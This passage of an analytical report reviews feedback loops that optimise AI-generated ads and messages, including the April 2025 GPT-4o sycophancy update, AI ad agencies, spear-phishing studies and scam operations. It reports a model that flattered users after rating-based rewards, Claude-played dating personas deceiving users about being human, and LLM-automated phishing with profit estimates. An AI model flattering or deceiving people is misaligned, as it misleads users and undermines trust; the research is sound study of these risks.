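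The checks also return reasons, which the generator uses to rewrite its draft. In one example, an ad for electric pianos promised free shipping, which the advertiser's page did not mention. After the check flagged this, the next draft offered delivery to the door, which was on the page.

About 87% of Interactor's descriptions passed the accuracy check, compared with 73% for a version that Baidu trained on the same rewards but that wrote only one draft. Interactor's predicted click rate was no lower, at 12.4% compared with 12.3%. The improvement in accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because the final evaluation used a different language model but the same checking instructions as Interactor's training.

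The live test covered more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million ad views. Baidu randomly chose which search results pages would include Interactor's descriptions, and removed an older source of descriptions from those pages. Ad revenue rose by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 1.40%. Interactor supplied only two candidate descriptions per ad, and a separate system chose among possibly thousands of combinations of title, description and image. Many users in the test group would therefore have seen text that Interactor did not write.

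Because Baidu randomised pages instead of people, the same user could see Interactor's text in one search and the old text in the next. This design works well for measuring immediate revenue, but it can't show whether people gradually come to trust or ignore the ads. That would require keeping each user in one group for weeks or months.

Human evaluators also graded 400 descriptions from each group, and the share with the top grade was 7 percentage points higher for Interactor. With samples of this size, the margin of error could be almost as large as the difference.

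Interactor has run on most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026. The model that predicts clicks updates every day on new user responses, so the reward can follow changes in taste. Wei, Wu and colleagues do not describe daily updates to the generator. Advertisers must authorise the use of generated text, but nobody approves the descriptions individually. More than 100 rules and several models automatically filter out unsuitable text, including 4.3% of health descriptions and 2.7% of financial ones each day. People evaluate samples before a new system launches and every month afterwards.

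### Comparing the four systems

| System | Form of update | Human gates | Compared with | Outcome measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor's subject lines | Reward model filters drafts and retrains if its accuracy drops | Engineers control the prompt and generator; nobody approves each line | Post's opening words | Visits | 1% |
| AdLlama | One offline round of generator training | Advertiser selects each text | Older imitation model | Click-through rate | 6.7% |
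| Meta's offline-to-online system | One rewrite guided by a fixed critic, then a bandit | People review every version before the test | Best human version | Open rate | 45.1% |
| Interactor | Generator trained on accuracy and predicted clicks; click predictor updates daily | Advertiser authorises use; people evaluate samples | Baidu's previous system | Ad revenue | 0.74% |

These gains cannot be used to rank the methods because the studies measured different things. Meta's 45.1% compares the best AI version of one email with the best human version, while AdLlama's 6.7% is an average over thousands of advertisers, some of whom may not have used its suggestions. Nextdoor counted all visits, including those unrelated to email, and Baidu measured revenue from ads that often carried someone else's description. A large improvement in the text can produce a small change in such broad measures.

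Some outcomes are also closer than others to what the sender wants. Revenue, the most direct measure for Baidu, rose by less than 1%. The largest gain was in opens, which require almost no effort from the reader. The gap could arise because some people attracted by a better subject line have no interest in the product, although differences between the tests could also explain it.

All three companies wrote to people who already used a platform or had some connection with the sender, and could expect their messages to arrive. Spammers write to strangers, and filters may block their most effective wording. The tests show that generated text can improve when a system learns from real responses, but the size of the gain may differ for unsolicited mail.

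None of the tests compared a later round of optimisation with an earlier one. Nextdoor's reward model could retrain itself, and Interactor's click predictor updates every day, but neither company has published a comparison with a copy that was not updated. The tests therefore do not show whether gains build up from one round to the next.

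## Loops observed running for weeks or months

A loop that runs for a month goes through many rounds, so its record can show whether results keep improving. But the record is hard to interpret because audiences, seasons and delivery systems change along with the messages.

### Four AI advertising agencies

According to Gilson (2026) in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Andrew Hall of Stanford launched Free Systems to research AI and politics fast enough to inform AI companies and governments. In October 2026, the group ran an experiment very close to the promoter's case, giving four teams of AI agents $100 a week each to win subscribers for the group's newsletter through Instagram ads. Bohrnsen (2026) calls these teams agencies in *Building a fully automated political ads agency*.

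In each agency, a "boss" agent read the newsletter's archive of about 40 posts and had designers draft ad ideas. An art director checked the drafts against the articles, an artist drew the ads, and a critic asked for revisions. The boss then divided the budget and launched the ads. An analyst studied the results, and the next round built on its findings by changing what the models read, without retraining them.

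In the first week, every agency split its money roughly evenly among three ads. Anthropic's agency did this to compare three themes: a research finding, its consequences and the newsletter's mission. OpenAI's agency did best that week with a simple poster for a study of whether AI models help would-be dictators. After two weeks, Free Systems dropped the agency that used Kimi, a Chinese model, because its results were poor.

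Over four weeks, the agencies made 79 ads, which got more than 27,000 views and brought in over 100 subscribers. By the end, they were gaining nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first week, at less than half the cost per subscriber. The lower cost adds little to the evidence of improvement, since tripling the number of subscribers on a fixed budget cuts the cost of each to a third.

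Free Systems had told the agencies that a subscriber was worth about $1. The budgets add up to $1,400, so the average subscriber cost up to $14. If the number of new subscribers per week rose steadily from 13 to 38, which fits the published totals, those in the fourth week would have cost about $8 each. Each dollar spent that week would have brought back about 13 cents, far too little to pay for another round. The ads cost 14 cents each to make, or about $11 in all, so nearly all the money went on showing them to people.

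A rise from 13 to 38 would be too large to be due to chance, but better ads are only one possible cause. Dropping Kimi's agency also improved the average without any learning. Even if that agency had won no subscribers, removing it would have cut the average cost by only a quarter, so this can explain only part of the improvement.

Meta's delivery system, which selects who sees each ad, was also learning. Each new subscriber gave it more information about who was likely to subscribe, so the same ad might have done better in week four than in week one. The experiment also ended a few days before the midterm elections of 3 November, when more people may have been interested in a newsletter about politics.

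The agencies had little data to learn from. The average ad got about 340 views and 1.3 subscribers. Even if all the ads had been equally good, more than a quarter would have brought in no subscribers. By the sample-size formula, it takes about 6,300 views per ad to detect a doubling of the subscription rate. An analyst could pool the results of several ads on the same topic, but each agency made only about 20 ads, and these differed in many other ways. The agencies could have found a topic that was several times as popular as the others, but they probably could not have detected much smaller differences.

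Free Systems had no control group. It could have kept showing the best poster from week one to a random part of the audience. If that poster's cost per subscriber had fallen by a similar amount, this would have suggested that the fall was due to Meta's delivery system or timing rather than the agencies.

Meta barred eight of the 79 ads for violating its policies, even though each agency had two AI agents, an art director and a critic, to review its work. These reviewers had the same goal as the rest of the agency. Without Meta's separate check, the eight ads would have run.

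### One agent with an advertising account

In January 2026, the owner of an AI consultancy ran a similar campaign with a single agent, described in Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* (2026). The owner gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, $1,500 and full control of a Meta advertising account, and told it to find subscribers for a newsletter on AI and marketing, ideally for less than $2.50 each. The owner typed one command each morning, which took about two minutes in all.

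The agent started each day with no memory of the day before, so it first read its logs. It then fetched the latest figures and decided what to change. For each decision, it wrote down its reasoning, its confidence and what would make it reconsider. After 31 days, the logs contained more than 5,500 lines.

The agent tried about 50 ads in eight formats and kept returning to rough sketches on whiteboards and notebook pages. On day 12, one whiteboard ad was bringing in sign-ups for $1.29 each, and the agent raised the daily budget from $50 to $60. It had the tools to check who was signing up but didn't use them until day 16. It then found that some new subscribers were cleaning companies and recruitment agencies, which had no use for the newsletter.

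The agent responded by writing itself a new rule to reject any ad that the owner of a local pizza shop would want to click. The rule could in principle improve the ads in every later round. But when the agent made five more selective ads, Meta's system showed only one of them to anybody, so writing more versions didn't guarantee that more would be tested.

After 21 days, the owner changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses. The cost per sign-up jumped to more than $50. The owner reversed the change a few days later, but the campaign never fully recovered. It ended with 243 sign-ups at $6.14 each.

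The owner describes this change as the most damaging event of the month, but the agent would probably have missed its target anyway. Even if all 243 sign-ups had come in the first 21 days, they would have cost about $4.16 each at the average rate of spending. The cost per useful subscriber was higher than $6.14, since some sign-ups came from the wrong audience.

### Guides written to rules from past posts

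*An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a longer loop, which ran from March to July 2026. The system writes guides to AI tools and promotes them in social media posts. Each post includes a request to comment with a keyword, and anyone who does so automatically receives the guide.

A person chooses each topic from a briefing, then must formally approve the outline and, later, the finished guide and its posts. Between the two approvals, an agent does the research and writing. It uses videos and forums to learn what people want to read, but must take its facts from official documentation. This limits how much the pursuit of popularity can reduce accuracy, although Hernandez and colleagues did not measure the guides' error rate.

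The feedback part of the loop runs without such approval. Twice a week, a separate program analyses the posts' results and rewrites a strategy file, which contains rules the writing agent must follow and discarded ideas it may not try again. The operator can override any rule, but the rules take effect without review. A person therefore sees every guide but may not notice how the rules behind the guides are changing.

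The operator reported spending about 1.5 hours a week making and publishing three guides, plus up to another 1.5 hours on community and distribution work. The system published 26 documented guides in five months, which is closer to one a week than three, though about 15 more may have gone unrecorded. In a later version that left out most of the promotion, each guide cost an average of $1.35 and took about ten minutes of the operator's time.

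The analysis program scores each post by this formula:

score = reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares

It has completed two rounds of analysis, the first on 16 posts over about a month and the second on 20 posts over about two months. The table shows the evidence from the second round.

| Lesson | Average score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ask readers to comment with a keyword | 314.1 (18 posts) | 182.5 without a keyword (2 posts) |
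| Open with the reader's situation or the tool | 340.5 and 317.0 (8 posts each) | 189.5 when opening with the author (4 posts) |
| Open with a contrarian claim | 387.5 | 300.9 for all posts |
| Avoid recently repeated topics | 346.2 | 230.4 for repeated topics |

The first lesson rests on only two posts without a keyword. It is also partly circular, because a post that asks for comments tends to get more of them, and the formula counts each comment three times. Hernandez and colleagues call this evidence directional rather than conclusive, but the writing agent still has to follow the rule.

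The other lessons come from dividing the same 20 posts in different ways, so they are not independent. Scores also varied widely for reasons unrelated to any rule, with monthly averages of 177, 448 and 221. If most of the posts that opened with the author fell in a weak month, they would have scored badly whatever their first sentence. A single successful post can also dominate an average. One post outside these two periods scored 5,670, almost as much as all 20 posts in the second round combined.

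The contrarian opening shows the danger of learning from so few posts. It averaged 817 in the first round, 1.83 times the average for all posts, and 387.5 in the second, 1.29 times the average. The average for all posts fell by 33%, which accounts for part of the drop, but the advantage of contrarian openings also shrank.

Readers may have tired of them. The first result may also have been partly luck, since the best of several styles tested on 16 posts tends to do worse next time even if readers' tastes stay the same.

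The general decline came after the program had begun to set binding rules. Hernandez and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a change in the platform's reach, tired readers or the choice of topics. The decline doesn't prove that the rules did harm, but results didn't improve steadily from one round to the next.

Binding rules also prevent the loop from detecting its mistakes. Unlike Thompson sampling, this system never retries a discarded idea. If the ban on openings about the author was a mistake, the system won't produce the posts that would show this unless the operator intervenes. A mistaken instruction to do something is easier to correct because the system keeps collecting results from posts that follow it. For example, the program withdrew an earlier preference for openings that told the author's own story after their scores fell.

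The score is also an imperfect measure of the goal, which is to bring people into an online community. Readers left 3,014 keyword comments over the five months. The community gained at least 612 members, about 290 of them through the posts, or roughly one for every ten comments. Optimising for comments could make the posts less appealing to the readers who join.

### Ad systems that train continuously

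The systems described so far in this section changed their notes but not their models. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs two systems that continuously retrain their models on live responses. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, GR4AD, which selects ads for a platform with more than 400 million users.

GR4AD is a generative system that selects existing ads and doesn't write new ones. Each ad gets a code made of three numbers, and ads with similar content tend to share the first ones. The model uses a user's history to predict promising codes one number at a time, much as a language model predicts words, and an index finds the ads that match. Because the model can't generate ad text, it can't produce a new false claim, though it can select an existing misleading ad if that earns more.

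GR4AD trains on the ads that users responded to, with purchases counting for more than clicks. It can also learn about ads it didn't show, using a reward model that estimates how much revenue they would have earned. The training software sends new weights to the live system in real time. Xue and colleagues don't describe any step where a person approves an update.

Because GR4AD trains continuously, its drift penalty compares the model's current predictions with its own recorded ones rather than with those of a fixed reference model. Outdated records made training unstable, so GR4AD drops the penalty for any group of ads on which its predictions have moved too far from the records. The penalty therefore slows individual changes but doesn't hold the model near a permanent starting point.

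*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for live-stream ads, in which a host sells products on camera. The products and prices can change within minutes, so the software recalculates every active ad's code once a minute. The model trains mainly on what users do. It uses reinforcement learning only in short bursts, because continuous use could overwrite what it had learned about real behaviour.

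In randomised tests, GR4AD raised advertising revenue by up to about 4% compared with Kuaishou's older system. TAGR raised it by 16.1% in a test of several weeks on more than 40 million users. Neither test included a copy of the new model with its weights frozen, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from continuous training. The nearest evidence is that adding the bursts of reinforcement learning raised TAGR's gain from 13.5% to 16.1%, but those bursts introduced a new kind of reward as well as fresher data. The published figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the gains grew during the test.

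Three things make continuous training easier for Kuaishou than for a system that writes messages. Kuaishou gets a constant stream of responses from hundreds of millions of users, while the promoter might have 100,000 addresses. GR4AD has 160 million parameters compared with AdLlama's 7 billion, so retraining it takes less compute. Kuaishou's models choose from finished ads, whereas a retrained generator produces new text that a person or a program has to check.

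### Joining generation to delivery

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *NextAds* that most personalised video advertising also works by selection. Advertisers prepare a small set of videos, software picks one for each viewer, and the responses influence only the next set. Xu and colleagues propose making each video at the moment of viewing instead. One agent would plan the video, another would produce it, and a third would check its claims and its use of personal data. A fourth would study the viewer's response and revise the next video.

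So far, Xu and colleagues have shown only examples and small benchmark tests. Their design would also make it hard to tell what viewers are responding to. If every viewer sees a different video, no single video has a click rate, so the system has to work out which shared features mattered. A viewer who stops watching may dislike the joke, the music or the product.

Meta has announced a similar goal. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) in October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described a future in which advertisers supply their objectives and financial details and Meta's software does the rest, Marketing Dive reported. By the time of the call, advertisers could already automate sales, app and lead-generation campaigns from start to finish, according to PPC Land. Zuckerberg said Meta's automated advertising products were generating revenue at an annual rate of more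 than $60 billion.

Rijo (2026) reported in *The week AI agents got the ad account* that AI agents gained the ability to change live ad campaigns in late August 2026. Meta's own AI can also edit an advertiser's material. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reported that Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for those edits. This gives advertisers a reason to check the edits but doesn't ensure that they will, and checking takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

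By late 2026, Meta had largely automated ad creation, editing and delivery. But the plans Zuckerberg described do not amount to a generator that retrains continuously on live responses, as Kuaishou's selection models do. Baidu's Interactor, whose click predictor is updated daily, comes closer.

AdExchanger (February 2026) relayed a Digiday report that many marketers thought it was too soon to hand their advertising work over completely to AI agents.

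### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used generator worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

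The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the user-rating reward is 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. Training on the main reward alone favours the honest answer. Training on both rewards with equal weight favours the flattering answer, which averages 0.75 compared with 0.70 for the honest one.

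As well as adding the ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI thought the combination had caused the problem, but it published no experiment showing how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

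An A/B test is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure if it measures what the training rewarded. People who enjoy flattery will give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and also favour the flattering model in a test. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

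People noticed the problem and reversed the update within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions given to it before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the harm. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

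OpenAI's staff chose the rewards and approved the release, so this loop was not closed. The check before release failed because staff trusted the measurements over the testers' doubts. The later correction worked partly because many people were using the same model and could compare its answers in public. Recipients of individually written emails would have more trouble spotting a pattern, because each sees only their own. A promoter's closed loop could also keep a harmful change for much longer, because the change might increase the opens and clicks that the loop measures.

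## Phishing experiments on human subjects

The commercial tests mostly involved ordinary messages to people who already used a platform. Phishing researchers study automated messages meant to deceive. They send people fake phishing emails with harmless links, count the clicks, and tell the recipients about the experiment afterwards.

In August 2024, Fred Heiding of Harvard and a colleague gave a conference talk on a "self-improving phishing bot". According to the abstract, *Devising and detecting spear phishing using data scraping, large language models* (BSides Las Vegas, 2024), the bot automated a whole campaign, from choosing targets to checking the results. The pair expected it to match human experts at up to 99% lower cost. They planned to test it on 200 people, but the abstract listed the results as pending.

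### The test of the "self-improving" tool

The results appeared in a journal two years later, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Spear phishing is phishing with messages tailored to the recipient. The researchers tested the tool on 101 people, who had signed up through flyers and mailing lists at and around universities and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Participants had also given their affiliation and field of work, which helped the tool identify them online.

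The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group received an email adapted from ordinary spam, and the second received one written by the researchers, who were phishing experts. For the other two groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a personalised email. In one of these groups, human reviewers could correct the information or the text before the email was sent. Both models date from 2024 and are old by late 2026.

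| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. For a rate of 54% among 26 people, the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 26) ≈ 0.098

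or about 10 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples.

The automated emails clearly beat the generic spam. Heiding and colleagues also conclude that they performed about as well as the experts' email, but the evidence for this is weak, because the true rate for automated emails could be almost 30 percentage points higher or lower than the experts' rate. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study with 25 people per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 35 points or more.

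The experts' result also depends on a single email, an invitation to join a research project, sent to everyone in that group. A formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 copies extended the link through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the intended version. The difference could easily be chance, but the click rate for the email as the experts designed it was 38%, based on 13 people.

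In this test, the automated emails drew the same number of clicks with and without human help. The helpers edited the text of 48% of the emails, usually by changing a word or two. The value of such human review would lie in stopping harmful messages, which was not the helpers' task.

### The designed loop and the tested one

In Heiding and colleagues' design, the tool's last step is to track outcomes and fine-tune the model. They write that click tracking allows the tool to update its prompts, templates and strategies, which they call a "self-learning feedback loop". Such a loop would update both the generator's instructions and its weights, which are two of the four kinds of update.

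The experiment tested neither kind. Human experts wrote the prompts, and the researchers list fine-tuning among their plans for future work. Each participant received one email, and no group received emails from a version of the tool that had learned from earlier clicks. In an appendix on European law, Heiding and colleagues write that the loop "continuously optimizes" for weaknesses that lead to clicks, but they report no measurements of this. The study is evidence that a model can research, write and send persuasive phishing emails, but not that the tool improves with use.

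The study was also too small to learn much from, as its two automated groups produced 28 clicks from 51 emails. Detecting an update that raised the click rate from 54% to 60% would take about 1,070 people for each version, in total roughly 20 times as many participants as the whole study had.

Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their automated emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in their 2023 study. But the 2023 emails came from an older model and a different method, so this improvement doesn't come from feedback. The 2023 figures are also all multiples of 25%, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

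### A larger study at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, conducted with TU Braunschweig, which has 7,741 employees. The researchers found public information online for 4,010 of them and generated an email for each, but sent only 3,310 of these emails. The other 700 people served as comparison groups, with 100 receiving targeted emails that a researcher wrote by hand and 600 receiving generic ones. Everyone without public information also got a generic email. The experiment is sometimes summarised as 4,010 automated emails with a click rate of 10.0%, which differs slightly from the paper's numbers.

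| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, automated | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Targeted, hand-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The published 10.0% is clicks as a share of emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The hand-written targeted emails had a higher click rate than the automated ones, although with 99 recipients their true rate could be from 17% to 34%.

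Czybik and colleagues report that automated targeting almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. Part of this difference arose because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, some of whom may have had inactive accounts. Among people with public information, about 7% clicked in the model-written generic emails and about 5% in the hand-written ones. In this fairer comparison, targeting slightly less than doubled the click rate.

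All these rates are far below those in the smaller study, and several differences between the studies could explain this. TU Braunschweig trains its staff regularly and warned them of a phishing exercise a week before the first emails. Heiding's participants were volunteers who expected marketing emails. Czybik and colleagues also used small open models run on their own hardware, and started with only an email address.

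The emails that people wrote did not depend on the models, so they give a rough idea of how much the audience mattered. The experts' email had a click rate of 54% in the smaller study, compared with 24% for hand-written targeted emails at TU Braunschweig. The generic emails had rates of 12% and 4%, respectively. The audience and the warning may therefore explain a two- to threefold difference. The gap for automated emails was larger, 54% against 10%, which suggests that the weaker models and more limited information also mattered. This split is rough, since the 12% is based on only three clicks.

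More personal information did not always make phishing emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of automated targeted emails into thirds by the length of the profile the software had compiled on each person. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. When the model had more material, it paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details. People with long profiles may also be harder to fool.

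In a survey for *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails containing up to four levels of detail about their jobs. With each additional level, the odds that a participant said they would open the link rose by 28%. Accurate details about roles and projects made an email more believable, but wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. In another user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also found the more personalised emails less suspicious. Neither study measured real clicks.

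A feedback loop could in principle learn which details to use, but the experiment at TU Braunschweig didn't include one. The researchers fine-tuned one model on invented profiles and emails, not on recipients' responses, and then sent a single round of emails. With 3,310 people, the study was large enough to detect a rise in the click rate from 10% to about 13% if half of them had received emails from an updated version of the model.

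### The claim of fifty times the profit

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. In their model,

profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w

where p is the chance that a recipient clicks and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. A successful attack brings in m, sending one email costs C, and preparing it takes t hours of a person's time. The wage w is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job.

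The click rates come from the experiment, but most of the other numbers are assumptions. The payoff of $136 is an industry estimate. For q, Heiding and colleagues use conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. They acknowledge that the rates for phishing may differ. The Storm pharmacy campaign turned about 0.27% of its visitors into buyers, less than half the lowest rate in the model, although buying pills is not the same as falling for a fraud. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) reports on a related analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports of attacks as well as clicks.

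At the middle conversion rate and the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the model gives a profit of $98 an hour for automated emails and $1.20 for the experts' email, a ratio of about 82. At the highest conversion rate, the ratio is about 36, so the claimed ratio of 50 lies between the two. At the lowest conversion rate, or at American wages, the experts lose money, so the ratio is meaningless.

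These ratios depend mainly on the model's assumed time per email, which is one minute for automated emails and 30 minutes for expert ones. But the experts wrote one email for their whole group, so 30 minutes of work covered 24 recipients. The table shows how the result changes at the middle conversion rate and the global wage.

| Assumption | Automated, profit per hour | Human, profit per hour | Ratio |
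|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes for each expert email | $98 | $1.20 | 82 |
| 30 minutes shared among 24 recipients | $98 | $80 | 1.2 |
| Click rates from TU Braunschweig, 7 minutes for each hand-written email | $15 | $4.30 | 3.4 |

Heiding and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their assumption. Sending everyone the same email about a research project works on a small group of academics but probably not on thousands of people with different jobs. An expert would have to research each of those people, which took about 34 minutes per target when the researchers tried it on four people. But the experiment did not measure the click rate of emails researched this way. At TU Braunschweig, a researcher spent seven minutes on each individually researched email and got more than twice the click rate of the automated emails, which is why the last row of the table gives a much smaller ratio.

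Profit per hour is also an awkward measure for a system that needs almost no human time. Halving the assumed minute of human time would double the automated system's hourly profit without making any email more effective. In the model, the profit per email is $1.63 for automation and $0.60 for the experts, a ratio of 2.7.

Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building the tool at $16,120 and calculate that, at the middle conversion rate, a phisher would need to target 9,878 people to recover it. With the click rate from TU Braunschweig, that number rises to about 66,000. At that click rate and the lowest conversion rate, each email would cost slightly more than it earned, so the campaign would never break even.

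Generated phishing emails still have a cost advantage. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate their 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. But none of this advantage comes from learning. Cheap research and writing could make a campaign profitable even if its emails never improved.

### Improvement over successive rounds

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing by sending them simulated attacks, has come closest to measuring improvement on real people. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares the company's AI system with its human experts on three occasions. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

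| Attacks created by | March 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human experts | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement, because the AI went from 31% less effective than the experts to 24% more effective. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the AI's own click rate never exceeded its 2023 level, while the experts' rate almost halved. Much of the relative gain therefore came from the experts' attacks becoming less effective, perhaps because Hoxhunt had trained the recipients. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the AI's 2023 click rate with the later ones, because the 2023 test used a single prompt to an older model.

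The last two rounds are more informative. The AI's click rate rose by about a third in four months, while the experts' rate hardly changed. Each round included 70,000 AI-generated simulations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Hoxhunt was refining both the model and the prompts during this time, and does not report how much of that work used click data or how much people did by hand. It also did not keep sending attacks from the November version for comparison. A better underlying model could have produced the same rise without any feedback. The AI's tasks included improving attacks that people had written, so its results partly reflect human work. Hoxhunt also sells the system it was testing.

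Experiments that do isolate repeated feedback have used software as the victim. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that feedback over successive rounds made phishing much more successful against four of six AI email agents, while the other two were comparatively stable. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki, 2025) also reported that phishing strategies improved over many generations, but a language model played the victims and rated how likely it was to click. These results make it plausible that a feedback loop could learn to deceive people better, but they have the same limits as other tests on simulated audiences.

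Ethics is one likely reason for the lack of such tests on people. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces. A feedback experiment would go further, since the system would keep developing the deceptions that worked. Czybik and colleagues read every email before sending it and removed four. Researchers testing a feedback loop would have to repeat this review in every round, so the experiment would not show what the loop does without human review.

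Telling people about the deception also changes the audience. At TU Braunschweig, anyone who clicked saw a page on how to recognise phishing. If the same employees took part in a second round, they might click less even if the emails had become more persuasive. A fair test would need new recipients in each round, as well as the randomised comparison with the original version described earlier.

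## Reports from real spam, fraud and influence campaigns

Criminals don't seek ethics approval, so they could already be running the feedback loops that researchers avoid testing on people. Most of the evidence comes from security firms that have obtained spammers' tools and AI companies that have caught people misusing their models.

### AkiraBot

*AkiraBot*, an April 2025 report by SentinelLABS, describes a tool that posted ads in the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. The ads offered to raise a site's search ranking for about $30 a month. 404 Media calls the offer a scam in *Scammers used OpenAI to flood the web with SEO spam*.

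AkiraBot copied text from each website and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to work it into a standard sales pitch. Each message therefore included a short description of the recipient's business, and the wording differed every time. SentinelLABS thinks this variety probably helped the messages get past spam filters. The tool targeted more than 420,000 sites, and its logs from January 2025 list more than 80,000 that it successfully spammed.

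The logs recorded whether messages were delivered, not how people responded to them. One file listed the sites where a message had gone through, sometimes with its text, and other files listed failures. Some versions also sent the operator updates on how the tool was performing on the sites' tests for bots. SentinelLABS describes no record of replies, clicks or sales, and no step in which results changed the pitch. The operator presumably knew how many customers had signed up, but the tool did not connect those customers to the messages they had received.

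AkiraBot got better at reaching websites only because someone kept rewriting it. New versions covered more types of site, as well as chat boxes.

Even with sales records, the tool would have learned slowly. If one site owner in 1,000 had signed up, detecting that a new pitch doubled that rate would have taken about 47,000 messages, more than half the number of sites the tool had reached by January (80,000).

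### Scams with a record of who paid

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on operations they have banned. For the scam and influence cases below, neither company describes software that measured how people responded and then rewrote its messages by itself, though some operations came close.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that OpenAI calls "Date Bait". The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating service and paid social media platforms to show them to Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each man to Telegram through a tracking link. There, staff and automated messages pressed him for larger and larger payments.

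Managers tracked each department's performance and received daily reports on every victim, including how much they still hoped to extract. The operation therefore had a generator, a means of delivery, a way to trace victims, and money as a much better response signal than clicks. A closed loop would also have needed software that used those figures to change the ads or scripts, and OpenAI describes none. Without it, the scammers said they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

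A network of more than 20 dating apps had far more data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an app studio in China used Claude to play over 4,700 fictional people while telling users that everyone on the apps was human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

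Each persona adapted to what its user wrote, as any chatbot does. But the personas all followed a fixed sequence of stages, and Anthropic describes no step in which successful conversations changed the instructions for later ones. The studio could have added one. If 10% of the 25,000 users paid, giving half of them a different script would have been enough to detect a rise to about 11%.

### Influence campaigns with little to learn from

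Influence campaigns have a harder measurement problem, because their operators want to change opinions and can usually count only views and likes.

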